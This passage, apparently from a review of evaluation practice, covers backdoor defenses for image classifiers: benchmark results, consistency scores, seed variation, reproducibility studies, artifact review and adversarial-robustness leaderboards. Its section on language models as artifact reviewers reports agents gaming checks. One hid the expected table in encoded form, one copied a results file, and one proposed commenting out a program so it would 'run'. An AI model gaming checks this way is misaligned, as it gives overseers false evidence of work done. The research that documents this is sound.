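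Finally, a result may depend on luck. For an attack that succeeds with probability $p$ in each of $N$ independent trials, Schwarzschild and colleagues calculate the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically shifts the result, as

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At a success rate of 69%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 trials and 15 points with ten. One of the four attacks had been tested in only ten trials on CIFAR-10, so chance alone could easily have moved its result from 69% to 54% or 84%. Running 900 triggered images through one poisoned model counts as a single trial, because all the answers share that model's quirks. Each new trial requires poisoning and training another model, which takes a lot of computing and is presumably why many teams run so few.

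### Whether variety is a fault

Abad and colleagues used three datasets, four models, five attacks and four poisoning rates in their own experiments. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 240 possible tests for each defense, not counting repeated runs, though the limits on clean-label attacks rule out a few. Two teams that each picked one test at random would have about a 1 in 240 chance of picking the same one.

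Research teams tend to choose similar test settings, which makes their results easier to compare, as Abad and colleagues concede about CIFAR-10. They seem to find papers too similar in some settings and too different in others. Most teams use the same few datasets and attacks, although more variety would show whether a defense works elsewhere. Poisoning rates and training settings vary from paper to paper, often for no stated reason, and readers learn very little from this variation.

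Some variety in tests is useful, since a defense for speech recognition needs tests on speech. Apruzzese and colleagues consider each of the 88 papers they examined legitimate on its own and object only to what the papers neglect as a group. The share using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to 50% in 2021, as more researchers turned to audio and to less common subjects such as games. Conferences would have discouraged this shift if they had required everyone to test only on the same photographs.

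A shared core of tests would not have that effect. Researchers who propose defenses for image classifiers, for example, would all report results on the same small set of tests and then add any others they liked. Readers could compare two defenses on the core tests and still learn from the extra ones what each defense is especially good for. Defenses that control training would need a separate core from those that work only with the finished model.

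The core does not need to include all 240 tests. Abad and colleagues recommend "diversity over quantity", meaning easy and hard datasets, different families of models, and old and new attacks. Twenty well-chosen tests would be enough to cover every pair of settings at least once, such as each attack with each model or each dataset with each poisoning rate. Twenty is the minimum because five attacks and four models make 20 pairs. A core of this size could still miss a failure that appears only with a particular combination of three settings, and the tests that cannot be run with Narcissus would need substitutes.

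A shared core of tests would not have to produce a single winner. Schwarzschild and colleagues built a common benchmark for six attacks on training data. On CIFAR-10, an attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker knew the model and the victim retrained only its last layer. When the victim trained a model from scratch, the same attack succeeded about 2% of the time, while another, Witches' Brew, reached 26%. The team concluded that the field needs several benchmarks.

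## Backdoor defenses under one set of tests

The surest way to compare two defenses is to run them in the same tests. Abad and colleagues did this for a sample of the backdoor defenses in their survey. They used three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small photographs) and ImageNet-1K (a much larger collection). They trained four types of model on each dataset. ResNet-18, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 are convolutional networks, which process an image by combining information from small neighboring patches. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of an image from its first layer.

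They poisoned the training data with five attacks: BadNets, Blended, WaNet, Narcissus and AdvDoor. AdvDoor adds a single precomputed pattern that already tends to fool models. They used poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also applied the defenses to unpoisoned models. They ran every defense with the default settings in its designers' code. In all, 2,798 runs succeeded.

Two of the five attacks, AdvDoor and Narcissus, failed on MNIST and ImageNet-1K even without a defense. AdvDoor succeeded on less than 6% of triggered MNIST images and less than 0.1% of triggered ImageNet-1K images. Abad and colleagues therefore leave both attacks out of most of their results for these datasets, and only the CIFAR-100 results show how the defenses perform against all five.

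### Low and high poisoning rates on CIFAR-100

The table gives average results for ten of the defenses, across all the attacks and models that the team could run.

| Defense | How it works | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 20% | CA at 0.5% | CA at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIBD | Uses adversarial examples to counter the backdoor | 0.0% | 23.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Metasift | Picks out training images that are probably clean | 8.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% | 9.1% |
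| I-BAU | Searches for changes that fool the model, then trains it to resist them | 24.6% | 26.2% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Trap and Replace | Lures the backdoor into one part of the network, then replaces that part | 26.7% | 17.5% | 55.2% | 48.4% |
| NAD | Retrains the model to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1% | 62.1% |
| PDB | Plants the defender's own backdoor to override the attacker's | 34.3% | 20.7% | 64.6% | 60.5% |
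| Spectral Signatures | Removes training images that look unusual inside the network | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Scale-Up | Flags inputs whose label survives when the pixel values are multiplied | 48.6% | 84.3% | 62.2% | 55.5% |
| Incompatibility Clustering | Separates training images that do not help the model learn one another | 55.9% | 95.1% | 69.2% | 63.9% |
| BadExpert | Builds a second model that knows only the backdoor, to flag triggered inputs | 66.8% | 98.7% | 81.0% | 80.1% |

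At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, Metasift leaves a lower attack success rate (ASR) than NAD, 8.3% against 32.0%. At 20%, NAD does better, with an ASR of 25.0% against Metasift's 68.3%. The ranking of the two defenses would therefore differ between a paper that tested them only at the low rate and one that tested them only at the high rate.

Neither paper should have recommended Metasift, however. Its clean accuracy (CA) was 12.6% at the low rate, while undefended, unpoisoned models averaged about 80%. A model that mislabels seven of every eight ordinary photographs is useless, so its low ASR means little. AIBD had an even lower ASR, 0.0%, but its models were even worse.

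Without Metasift and AIBD, the order changes much less. I-BAU, Trap and Replace, NAD and PDB have lower ASRs than the other four defenses at both rates. NAD and PDB swap places, but they are only 2.3 points apart at the low rate and 4.3 at the high rate. On this evidence, the poisoning rate affects the ranking less than the Metasift example suggests, if readers first discard the defenses that ruin the model.

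The mix of attacks in the averages also seems to change with the poisoning rate. NAD's ASR falls from 33.2% at a poisoning rate of 1% to 20.5% at 5%, probably because Narcissus can poison at most 1% of CIFAR-100 and so drops out of the average at higher rates. That is more likely than heavier poisoning making a backdoor easier to remove. Five attacks averaging 33.2% add up to 166 points, and four averaging 20.5% add up to 82. The difference of 84 points is about what Narcissus scored against an undefended ResNet-18. The figures are therefore consistent with NAD doing nothing against Narcissus and working equally well against the other four attacks at both rates.

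The same effect cannot explain Metasift's rise. Even if Metasift had blocked Narcissus completely at 0.5%, its average over the other four attacks would have been only 10.4%, far below 68.3%. Stronger attacks probably explain part of the rise. BadExpert barely interferes with either the model or the backdoor, so its ASR, which climbs from 67% to 99%, is a rough guide to how well the attacks work without a defense. The undefended ASR at each poisoning rate would settle the question, but Abad and colleagues publish only an average over the rates.

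### Metasift on a larger dataset

On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept CA high and brought ASR close to zero. Its CA stayed at about 71% at every poisoning rate, and its ASR never exceeded 1.4%. NAD, one of the two best defenses on CIFAR-100, reduced CA to 0.1%, no better than random guessing. Judged on both measures, NAD is far more useful than Metasift on CIFAR-100 but far less useful on ImageNet-1K. This reversal is better evidence than the results at different poisoning rates that a result from one test may not carry over to another.

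Abad and colleagues do not explain why Metasift ruined the models trained on CIFAR-100 but not those trained on ImageNet-1K. It may have kept too few images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a strict selection could leave too little to learn from. Making Metasift keep more images would test this.

NAD's results on ImageNet-1K also show how meaningless ASR becomes once a model has collapsed. The average ASR was 42.9% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and exactly 50.0% at the other three rates. It was also 50.0% for unpoisoned models, which had no backdoor to trigger. These averages match simple fractions, three sevenths and one half, which suggests that each collapsed model assigned every image to a single class, so its ASR was either 100% or zero. At the 0.5% rate, that class would then have been the attacker's target in three of seven models by chance.

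None of the other defenses removed the backdoor from the ImageNet-1K models while keeping them accurate. I-BAU brought ASR below 5%, but CA was only 1% to 2%. BadExpert kept CA at about 77%, but more than half of the triggered images still worked. PDB, AIBD and Incompatibility Clustering did not finish within ten hours, so they have no results.

Missing runs distort some of the averages. BadExpert's CA on unpoisoned ImageNet-1K models averaged 78.7%, nine points higher than the average for models with no defense. BadExpert only flags suspicious inputs, so it should not improve a model. It probably failed to finish on some of the weaker models, and leaving them out raised its average. Two rows of such a table may therefore cover partly different sets of models. Averaging only over the combinations that every defense completed would avoid this, but one defense that often fails would then remove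 many results for all the others.

A defense's performance also depends on the type of model and the attack. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace brought ASR down to about 7% on DenseNet-121 but only to 51% on ViT-B/16. Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the five attacks, with an ASR of 93.8%. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defense that works against hard attacks may still fail against easy ones, so researchers need to test both. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues had already found similar unevenness in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, where they ran 12 defenses against 14 attacks and the defenses often failed on certain attacks.

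### A score for consistency across datasets

To sum up how much a defense's results depend on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduce the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). One experiment here means a fixed choice of model, attack and poisoning rate, repeated on each of $n$ datasets. If $A_{e,i}$ is the ASR in experiment $e$ on dataset $i$, and there are $m$ experiments, then

$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{e=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|A_{e,i}-\mu_e\right|, \qquad \mu_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{e,i}.$$

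If a defense leaves ASRs of 10%, 40% and 100% on the three datasets in a single experiment, the mean is 50%, and the three results differ from it by 40, 10 and 50 percentage points. The MADS is the average of these differences, 33.3. A lower score means more consistent results.

A defense can get a good consistency score without being useful. One that never works has ASRs of 100%, 100% and 100%, which gives it a perfect score of zero. One that ruins every model in a way that stops it from ever giving the attacker's answer also scores zero. A defense with ASRs of 0%, 0% and 30% is clearly better than either, but it scores 13.3.

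Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had the MADS scores closest to zero, but all three failed on ImageNet-1K. I-BAU destroyed the models, Trap and Replace left them with a CA of about 14%, and PDB did not finish. Abad and colleagues point out these failures but still present a low MADS as a sign of consistency. PDB's score covers only the other two datasets, so it is on a different scale. With ASRs between 0% and 100%, the highest possible MADS is 50 for two datasets and 44.4 for three.

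MADS also reflects differences unrelated to the defense. WaNet's average ASR against an undefended DenseNet-121 was 99.9% on MNIST, 45.3% on CIFAR-100 and 68.1% on ImageNet-1K. If those averages came from one experiment, using no defense would give a MADS of 19.2, only because the attack works better on some datasets than on others. A more useful score would measure how much of the original ASR the defense removed, leave out attacks that never worked, and count a ruined model as a failure.

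### Repeating the same test

Abad and colleagues ran the same test ten times for each defense, using BadNets against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy (CA) barely changed between runs for most defenses, but attack success rate (ASR) fluctuated widely for more than half of the defenses. Someone who tested one of those defenses only once could have reported an unusually good or bad result without knowing it.

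Some of this variation can come from the attack. A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the model's initial weights and the order of the images. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) compares models trained with five different seeds on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%. ASR varied by less than half a percentage point for BadNets and two other attacks, but ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% for WaNet. A defense tested on the weakest of the five WaNet models would start with a 36-point advantage over one tested on the strongest.

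Since BadNets varied so little there, the defenses probably caused most of the variation Abad and colleagues saw. The comparison is not exact, because they altered only 250 training images, a tenth of the rate in the other experiment, and a backdoor may form less reliably with so few altered images.

Defenses also differ in how predictable their effects are. *TARE* (2026) examines how much a defense harms a model that was never poisoned, and how well results from similar models predict that harm. The average prediction error was under 0.7 percentage points for NAD and for plain fine-tuning, which trains the model further on clean images. It was between 1.6 and 6.8 points for I-BAU, Neural Cleanse (which reconstructs possible triggers) and two other defenses. A single run may be enough for a rough comparison of NAD with fine-tuning, but not for comparing two of the less predictable methods.

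Too few repetitions can produce a statistically significant difference that disappears when more are run. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) tests backdoor defenses for network-intrusion detectors that many devices train together. On one dataset, the gap between defenses appeared large and significant with three seeds but was no longer significant with six. In another comparison, the extra seeds raised one defense's measured attack success rate from 36% to 48%.

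Random variation does not explain the largest differences on CIFAR-100. Suppose ASR typically shifts by 20 points from one run to the next, a pessimistic guess for most defenses. At the 0.5% poisoning rate, each average covers up to 20 combinations of attack and model, so chance would typically shift an average by about 4.5 points ($20/\sqrt{20}$) and the gap between two averages by about 6.3. Under this assumption, the 2.3-point gap between NAD and PDB could easily be due to chance, but the 24-point gap between Metasift and NAD is nearly four times the typical shift.

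### The effect of default settings

Abad and colleagues call default settings the only fair and realistic choice, while admitting that they "probably did" underestimate several defenses. Tuning some defenses more than others would be unfair, but the defaults were not equally suitable for these tests. CIFAR-10 is the most common dataset in backdoor-defense papers, so designers probably chose many of the defaults for it, and Abad and colleagues did not use it. A defense tuned on harder data would have had an advantage.

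A real defender would not always keep a defense's default settings. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate (ASR), and so cannot tune the defense to remove the backdoor. But measuring clean accuracy (CA) takes only some clean, labeled images, and anyone who saw it drop from 80% to 12% would try other settings before using the model.

A more generous test gives very different results. In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) saved several versions of each repaired model, for example after different numbers of I-BAU's repair rounds. They kept the version with the highest CA among those with an ASR of 10% or less. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 data poisoned with BadNets, CA fell by 4.6 points with I-BAU and 9.0 with NAD. Under Abad and colleagues' defaults, CA fell by about 40 points with I-BAU and about 12 with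 NAD, even on models with no backdoor.

The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because the second averages over four types of model and the teams set up their tests differently. Still, most of I-BAU's large loss probably comes from its settings. Song and colleagues used the ASR to choose a version of each defense, which a real defender could not do, so their results make the defenses look better than they would in practice. Default settings make them look worse. A fair protocol could test the same number of settings for each defense, choose among them by CA alone, and measure ASR only afterwards.

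The ranking of the defenses depended on the model, even when their settings were chosen by the same rule. I-BAU lowered clean accuracy less than NAD did on ResNet-18, but on PreActResNet18, a close variant, NAD lowered it by 0.5 points and I-BAU by 3.9.

The same experiments show that CA can hide a large loss of accuracy in one class. A defense called ANP, which removes neurons sensitive to small disturbances, lowered CA by only 1.9 points on the CIFAR-100 model poisoned with BadNets, but accuracy on the attacker's target class fell by 52 points. With 100 equally large classes, that loss lowers CA by just 0.52 points. In the road-sign example, the defended model would no longer mistake stop signs for speed-limit signs, but it would also miss many genuine speed-limit signs. Reporting accuracy on the worst class alongside the average would expose such damage without extra runs.

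### Which defenses the study tested

Abad and colleagues list 16 defenses, which matches the count in their abstract but not the 15 given in their discussion of limitations. Thirteen appear in the main results. The team tested the other three, Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN, separately as detectors of poisoned models. These detectors generally caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks but missed Narcissus. The team describes ten poisoned models and no clean ones for this test, so a detector that flagged every model would get a perfect score.

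The 16 defenses tested are about 9% of the 183 in the survey and are not a random sample. Abad and colleagues required public code that ran, tried to cover each major type of defense and preferred recent methods when several were alike. Defenses without working code might do better or worse. All the tests used images, so the results do not apply to defenses for text or speech. The five attacks were also ready-made. The team recommends that every paper include an adaptive attack, but did not design any against these defenses. Metasift, which had an excellent result on ImageNet-1K, could therefore fail against an attacker who knows how it selects its images.

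Outside researchers would need the code to check the study's stranger results. For example, an undefended ResNet-18 reached 57.7% CA on ImageNet-1K without poisoning and 64% to 65% with it. Poisoning should not raise accuracy that much, so the runs probably differed in some other way. Abad and colleagues write that all their results are in a public repository, but they add in a footnote that they will release the code and additional results only after the paper is accepted. In September 2026, Song and colleagues still cited the study as a preprint, and neither a published version nor the code appears to have come out since.

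## Whether published code reproduces published results

Once Abad and colleagues release their code, other researchers can start checking the study's stranger numbers, but the code might not run on another computer, or it might give different numbers from those in the paper. Even if the numbers matched, the experiment might not support the paper's claim. By Abad and colleagues' count, about 80% of backdoor-defense papers come with code, which is the easiest requirement to meet. Nobody seems to have measured how often the code runs, the numbers match or the experiments support the claims, but several teams have tried to do so for security research more broadly.

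### Running the code from 744 papers

*Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the largest reproducibility study of machine learning. The researchers collected 744 papers from 2013 to 2022 at the same four leading security conferences that Abad and colleagues searched. They included any paper that trained a machine-learning model, so the sample mixes papers that attack models with papers that use them for tasks such as detecting malware or guessing passwords. The checking took more than eight person-years and 10,000 hours of computing.

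The team looked for code in each paper, on the authors' websites and through search engines. They followed the authors' instructions and, if the code failed, spent up to an hour trying to fix it. They stopped training any model after ten hours, even when the authors recommended training for months. They counted a result as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published figure. A second person reviewed each attempt, and the team kept the more favorable outcome.

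Of the 744 papers, 298 (40%) came with code. About 20% of these artifacts reproduced the published results, which is about 8% of all 744 papers. About 56% of the artifacts did not run at all. The paper gives the share that ran as 44% in one place and 42% in another. Its counts for the separate conferences add up to 136 artifacts that ran, or 46% of 298, but those counts include four artifacts too many.

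The other 92% of papers were not necessarily wrong. By the same counts, 66 of the artifacts that ran lacked some file or setting, or produced nothing to compare with the paper. One program ended by printing "DONE!" but gave no output showing the performance gain its paper had reported. Another 70 artifacts gave comparable numbers, and 59 of these, about five in six, matched the published results. The rate across the field may be lower, since authors who package their code well may also run their experiments more carefully.

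Older papers were also at a disadvantage, because the most common obstacle was that software the code depended on had changed or disappeared since publication. Some code that failed in this study probably worked when it was written, and some would have worked again after a second hour of repairs.

### Newer papers share more code

The figures cover 2013 to 2022, a decade in which habits were changing. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, extended the count to 2023 at four other conferences: ACSAC, AsiaCCS, EuroS&P and WiSec. This time they covered all of computer security, including machine learning.

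| | Leading conferences, machine learning, 2013–2022 | Applied conferences, all topics, 2013–2023 | Applied conferences, machine learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 744 | 2,009 | 324 |
| Papers with an artifact | 298 (40%) | 579 (29%) | 115 (36%) |
| Share of artifacts that ran | 42% to 46% | 35% | 39% |

Only 78 of the 2,009 papers (3.9%) had runnable code designed to reproduce their results. Much of the other code consisted of tools or demonstrations, which can be useful without repeating any experiment.

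The yearly figures behind these averages rose steeply. In 2013, 3.3% of the papers at these conferences came with code, and 0.8% had code that still ran. In 2023, the shares were about 50% and 21%, so about 42% of that year's artifacts ran, compared with 26% of those from 2018. Better habits probably explain part of this improvement, but newer code has also had less time to break.

Of the 167 artifacts with complete instructions, 78 (47%) ran, compared with 20% of those with an empty instruction file. Instructions take little effort to write, but adding them to broken code would not fix it, and careful authors probably write both better instructions and better code.

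### What artifact review adds

Many conferences now ask a committee to try out the artifacts of accepted papers. The committee awards badges to artifacts that are available, that work, or that reproduce the main results. For its 2026 security conference, USENIX rejects papers whose authors withhold their artifacts without a good reason, but checks that the code runs and reproduces the results remain optional. A reader can infer from acceptance at USENIX that the promised code exists, but not that anyone has run it. IEEE S&P only "strongly encouraged" authors to share artifacts for its 2026 conference.

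Such rules clearly affect how many authors take part in the review. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security*, a page in an open database of artifact reviews, credits mandates like the one USENIX Security introduced in 2025 with more than doubling participation in a single year. Their effect on sharing itself is less clear. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to find artifact links in nearly 9,000 papers published at the four leading conferences since 2000. Sharing rose steadily, but recent policy changes did not consistently bring further increases. Both findings could be right if many authors who joined the review would have put their code online anyway.

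Whether review improves the code is harder to establish. Olszewski and colleagues (2023) compared the share of papers with code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security set up its committee, and found no statistically significant difference ($p = 0.068$). But they pooled all four conferences, and the other three had no committee during those years, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Artifacts that went through the USENIX review ran more often than those that did not, though the sample was too small for a statistical test.

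The 2025 study offers better evidence, because ACSAC and WiSec had both started reviewing artifacts in 2017. At ACSAC, the share of artifacts that ran was 7 to 54 percentage points higher among reviewed artifacts than among unreviewed ones (95% confidence interval). At WiSec, the interval ran from 18 points lower to 27 points higher, so review may have made no difference. ACSAC's reviewers spend a month corresponding with authors, who can fix problems and resubmit, while WiSec's reviewers try the artifact and report what happened. This difference could plausibly explain ACSAC's better results, but authors choose whether to submit their artifacts for review, and those with working code have the most reason to do so.

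Readers also learn little from a badge about how much of an experiment the reviewers repeated. According to secartifacts, a website about artifact review at security conferences, reviewers need only obtain results that support the main claims within an allowed tolerance, and researchers can propose smaller versions of lengthy experiments. SC25, a supercomputing conference, allots reviewers eight hours per artifact. In that time, a single graphics processor could complete about one five-hundredth of the comparison by Abad and colleagues. Reviewers may even test the wrong claims. D'Elia and colleagues (2025) warn that artifact reviewers have little contact with paper reviewers, so the two groups may differ on what a paper's main claims are.

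Artifacts that have earned badges can also be hard to reuse, and some soon stop working. Jelena Mirkovic, Qishen Sam Liang and David Balenson of the University of Southern California tried to reuse 97 artifacts that had earned one of the top badges at ACSAC or at PETS, a privacy conference. Ballon (2026), in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*, reports that about 12% were missing or incomplete and another 23 needed special hardware or software. The team got 43 of the remaining 62 running within an hour without the authors' help. Three artifacts that had worked during the study failed within four months.

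Reviewers also take a risk when they run strangers' code. Olszewski and colleagues found an artifact that switched off a standard protection against memory attacks and never switched it back on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026) points out that artifact review does not normally include checks for such dangers. Anyone who re-runs defenses for a shared record would need to isolate each one from the rest of the system.

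### Language models as artifact reviewers

Because this work is slow and reviewers are volunteers, researchers have tried to hand some of it to language models. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit with three parts. The first reads the paper and its instructions and estimates how easy the work is to reproduce. The second is an agent (a language model that can issue commands to a computer) that installs the code and tries to run it. The third looks for common flaws in the experiment.

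They compared the first two parts with the human verdicts from the 2023 study and report an accuracy of 72%. Labelling every artifact "does not run" would have been 73.8% accurate, because the human testers could not run 93 of the 126 artifacts without repairs. The toolkit got only nine of the 33 runnable artifacts working. It also reported success on 11 that the humans had marked as failures, though some of these may be real repairs, since the agent could fix problems as it went.

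The part that reads papers was meant to save effort by rejecting those whose code was very unlikely to run. Heye and colleagues stress that it kept almost 95% of the runnable papers, but it kept nearly all the others too. Their percentages imply that it rejected only six of 130 papers, and three of those six had code that ran.

The toolkit relied on small models from 2024, so its results are a poor guide to what current agents can do. During development, the agent proposed commenting out an entire program, which made the program "run" without doing anything. This mistake would still worry anyone who planned to automate a leaderboard.

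*Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (Baek and Pradel, 2026) describes a system designed with this kind of shortcut in mind. An agent receives a paper, its artifact and one table of results with the digits replaced by question marks, and must write a script that fills in the table. The system runs the script in a fresh environment and tells the agent which numbers match, without revealing the right answers for the others. A language model then examines how the script obtained its numbers.

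The precautions were added because of what agents did in early trials. One agent that could see the expected table stored it in the script in encoded form to get around a rule against copying the numbers directly. Another copied a results file included in the paper's artifact. Both scripts would have printed the right numbers whether or not the experiment worked.

With the precautions in place, the agent reproduced 44 of 60 tables (73%) from 23 software-engineering papers. Each table took 48 minutes and cost $0.45 on average. The agent also helped the researchers find 20 previously unknown errors in the papers or their artifacts. But Baek and Pradel had already confirmed by hand that all 60 tables were reproducible, and they excluded work that needed special hardware or gave different results each time. Backdoor defenses usually need graphics processors, and their results vary from run to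 run, so the 73% success rate would probably not carry over to them.

### Working code and flawed experiments

A paper's conclusion can be wrong even if its code reproduces every number. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. Those papers use machine learning for security tasks such as detecting malware or network intrusions, so the study does not show how common these pitfalls are in research on protecting the models themselves.

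One pitfall is that a model can learn an irrelevant pattern in the data. If most of the attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, an intrusion detector may learn to recognize that part's addresses instead of the attacks. It will then score well every time somebody reruns the test, but fail when an attack comes from elsewhere.

Another pitfall is an unsuitable measure of success. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. Given 100 attacks and 10,000 harmless events, it raises 99 correct alarms and 100 false ones. The published accuracy of 99% is correct and reproducible, but about half the alarms are false.

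A paper can have one of these pitfalls without being wrong. Heye and colleagues report from the same dataset that the most common pitfall, data that do not fully represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers. Arp and colleagues concede that some bias of this kind is usually inevitable, and they criticize papers partly for not discussing it.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) examined 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 that depend on large language models. More than half of them study the security or safety of the models themselves. Two people reviewed each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers' authors had discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found.

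Evertz and colleagues also measured how much some pitfalls distort results. When they let 20% of the test data leak into a model's training, its F1 score rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Anyone who reran the experiment with the same leaked data would get the same inflated score.

### When the built-in check is wrong

Some artifacts include their own test of whether the experiment worked, and this test can also fail. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026) audited research in which language models try to confirm known flaws in ordinary software. Chen fixed the audit plan in advance and found 104 suitable papers from 2023 to August 2026, of which 59 (56.7%) had an artifact that Chen could access. In a sample of 18, ten ran without help and one more ran after Chen installed missing packages.

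Chen then examined one benchmark in detail. It contains 102 software flaws, each with a script that is supposed to trigger the flaw and report success. 58 of the scripts contained the identifying number of a different flaw from the one on the label. Chen also ran some of the scripts against versions of the software in which developers had fixed the flaw. The scripts still reported success in 20 of 30 cases. In 7 of 19 cases, they reported success even when the input was harmless.

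One script was supposed to exploit a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It caused a repeatable crash, but the crash was unrelated to the flaw. The script passed an empty value to one of the library's functions, which crashes any version, repaired or not.

Chen calls these results exploratory, and they come from a single benchmark. Some of the supposedly repaired versions came from outdated software sources that did not include the repair, so the figure of 20 out of 30 may be too high. Still, the OpenSSL case shows why a test needs a control, a run in which the effect should be absent. For backdoor defenses, the control is the unpoisoned model.

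### What "verified" should mean in a shared record

If a reference leaderboard marked results as "verified", readers could take that to mean anything from a working link to a sound experiment. An entry would be much more useful if it named the people who repeated the test and described how they did it. Sysartifacts' *Badges* quotes the usual definition of a "Results Reproduced" badge from the computing society ACM, which requires someone other than the authors to obtain the main results, partly with the authors' own artifacts. Because the testers may reuse the original code, a mistake in it can survive the check. An entry should state whether they ran that code or wrote their own. It should also disclose whether they have a competing defense, since that would give them little reason to make the tested defense look good.

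The entry also has to specify the evaluation protocol and the version of the code the testers ran. Metasift kept its models accurate on ImageNet-1K but ruined their accuracy on CIFAR-100, so a mark of approval next to its name would be meaningless unless the entry named the dataset. The entry should also include the results for an undefended model and an unpoisoned one.

It is harder to decide how close the new result must come to the published one. Olszewski and colleagues allowed a difference of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2025. If 5% means 5% of the published figure, a clean accuracy (CA) of 90% could fall to 85.5% and still pass, although a 4.5-point loss matters to anyone choosing a defense. Under the same reading, a published attack success rate (ASR) of 5% could rise only to 5.25%, which is about two more successful attacks per 900 images. Random variation between training runs would often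 exceed that.

A better tolerance would take this variation into account. Suppose the authors report an average over $n_1$ runs and the testers get an average over $n_2$ runs, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, which measure how much single runs vary. Chance typically shifts the gap between the two averages by

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1}+\frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}.$$

If the authors report an ASR of 5% over ten runs, the testers get 9% over five, and both standard deviations are 6 points, the difference between the two averages would typically vary by about 3.3 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. With one run each, the difference would typically vary by 8.5 points, and even a result of 20% would be hard to distinguish from 5%. This rule alone would therefore reward authors for running few tests.

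ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, also requires that differences in the results not change the paper's main claims. If the authors claim their defense beats a rival whose ASR is 12%, an ASR of 9% in the repeat is consistent with that claim, but 14% contradicts it. The testers should write down both limits before they start, or they may be tempted to choose a tolerance that fits their results.

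Finally, each entry needs a date, because code can stop running when the software it depends on changes. The old result is still good evidence of how the defense performed in that test, but nobody can try the same code against a new attack without repairing it, and the repaired version would need its own check.

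## Leaderboards for adversarial examples

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers that resist adversarial examples, already meets many of the requirements for a trustworthy shared record. Its organizers test nearly every entry themselves under one protocol and offer most of the models for download. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built it because it was often unclear which of the defenses in more than 3,000 papers worked. A second leaderboard, AttackBench, ranks the attacks that testers use.

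Two earlier projects had weaknesses that RobustBench tries to avoid. DEEPSEC, a 2019 testing platform, averaged a defense's results over several attacks. If three attacks leave a model with robust accuracies of 80%, 70% and 0%, the average is 50%, but a real attacker would use the third attack. RobustML, a website, collected designers' claims about their defenses and outsiders' attempts to refute them, but too few outsiders took part. RobustBench therefore runs a standard set of attacks on every model and also accepts results from outsiders.

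### The limit on changes to an image

Each pixel of a color image has a red, a green and a blue value, usually from 0 to 255. On RobustBench's main list, an attacker may change each value in CIFAR-10's small photographs by at most 8. Researchers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, so they write this limit as 8/255. They call it an $\ell_\infty$ limit, meaning that only the largest change to any single value counts. The limit for ImageNet is 4/255.

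Another CIFAR-10 list uses an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 on the straight-line distance between the original and the changed image. The two limits allow different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ limit allows, moves the image a distance of $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. But the $\ell_2$ limit lets an attacker change one value by half its full range, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. A model can do well under one limit and badly under the other, so each has its own ranking.

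The limits keep changes small enough that a person should still give each image its original label. Croce and colleagues consider resistance to such changes necessary for a robust model but not sufficient. On the software's download page, they give an example with 1,000 photographs covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary classifier labeled 74.4% of them correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for three models trained to resist attacks. Such training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, and RobustBench ranks models separately on their resistance to that damage.

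### The four attacks in AutoAttack

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, fixed the settings because many earlier tests had failed through poor tuning. Most of those tests relied on projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly changes the image a little in the direction that raises the model's error fastest, and pulls it back whenever the total change exceeds the allowed limit. Croce and Hein trace many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the way it measures error.

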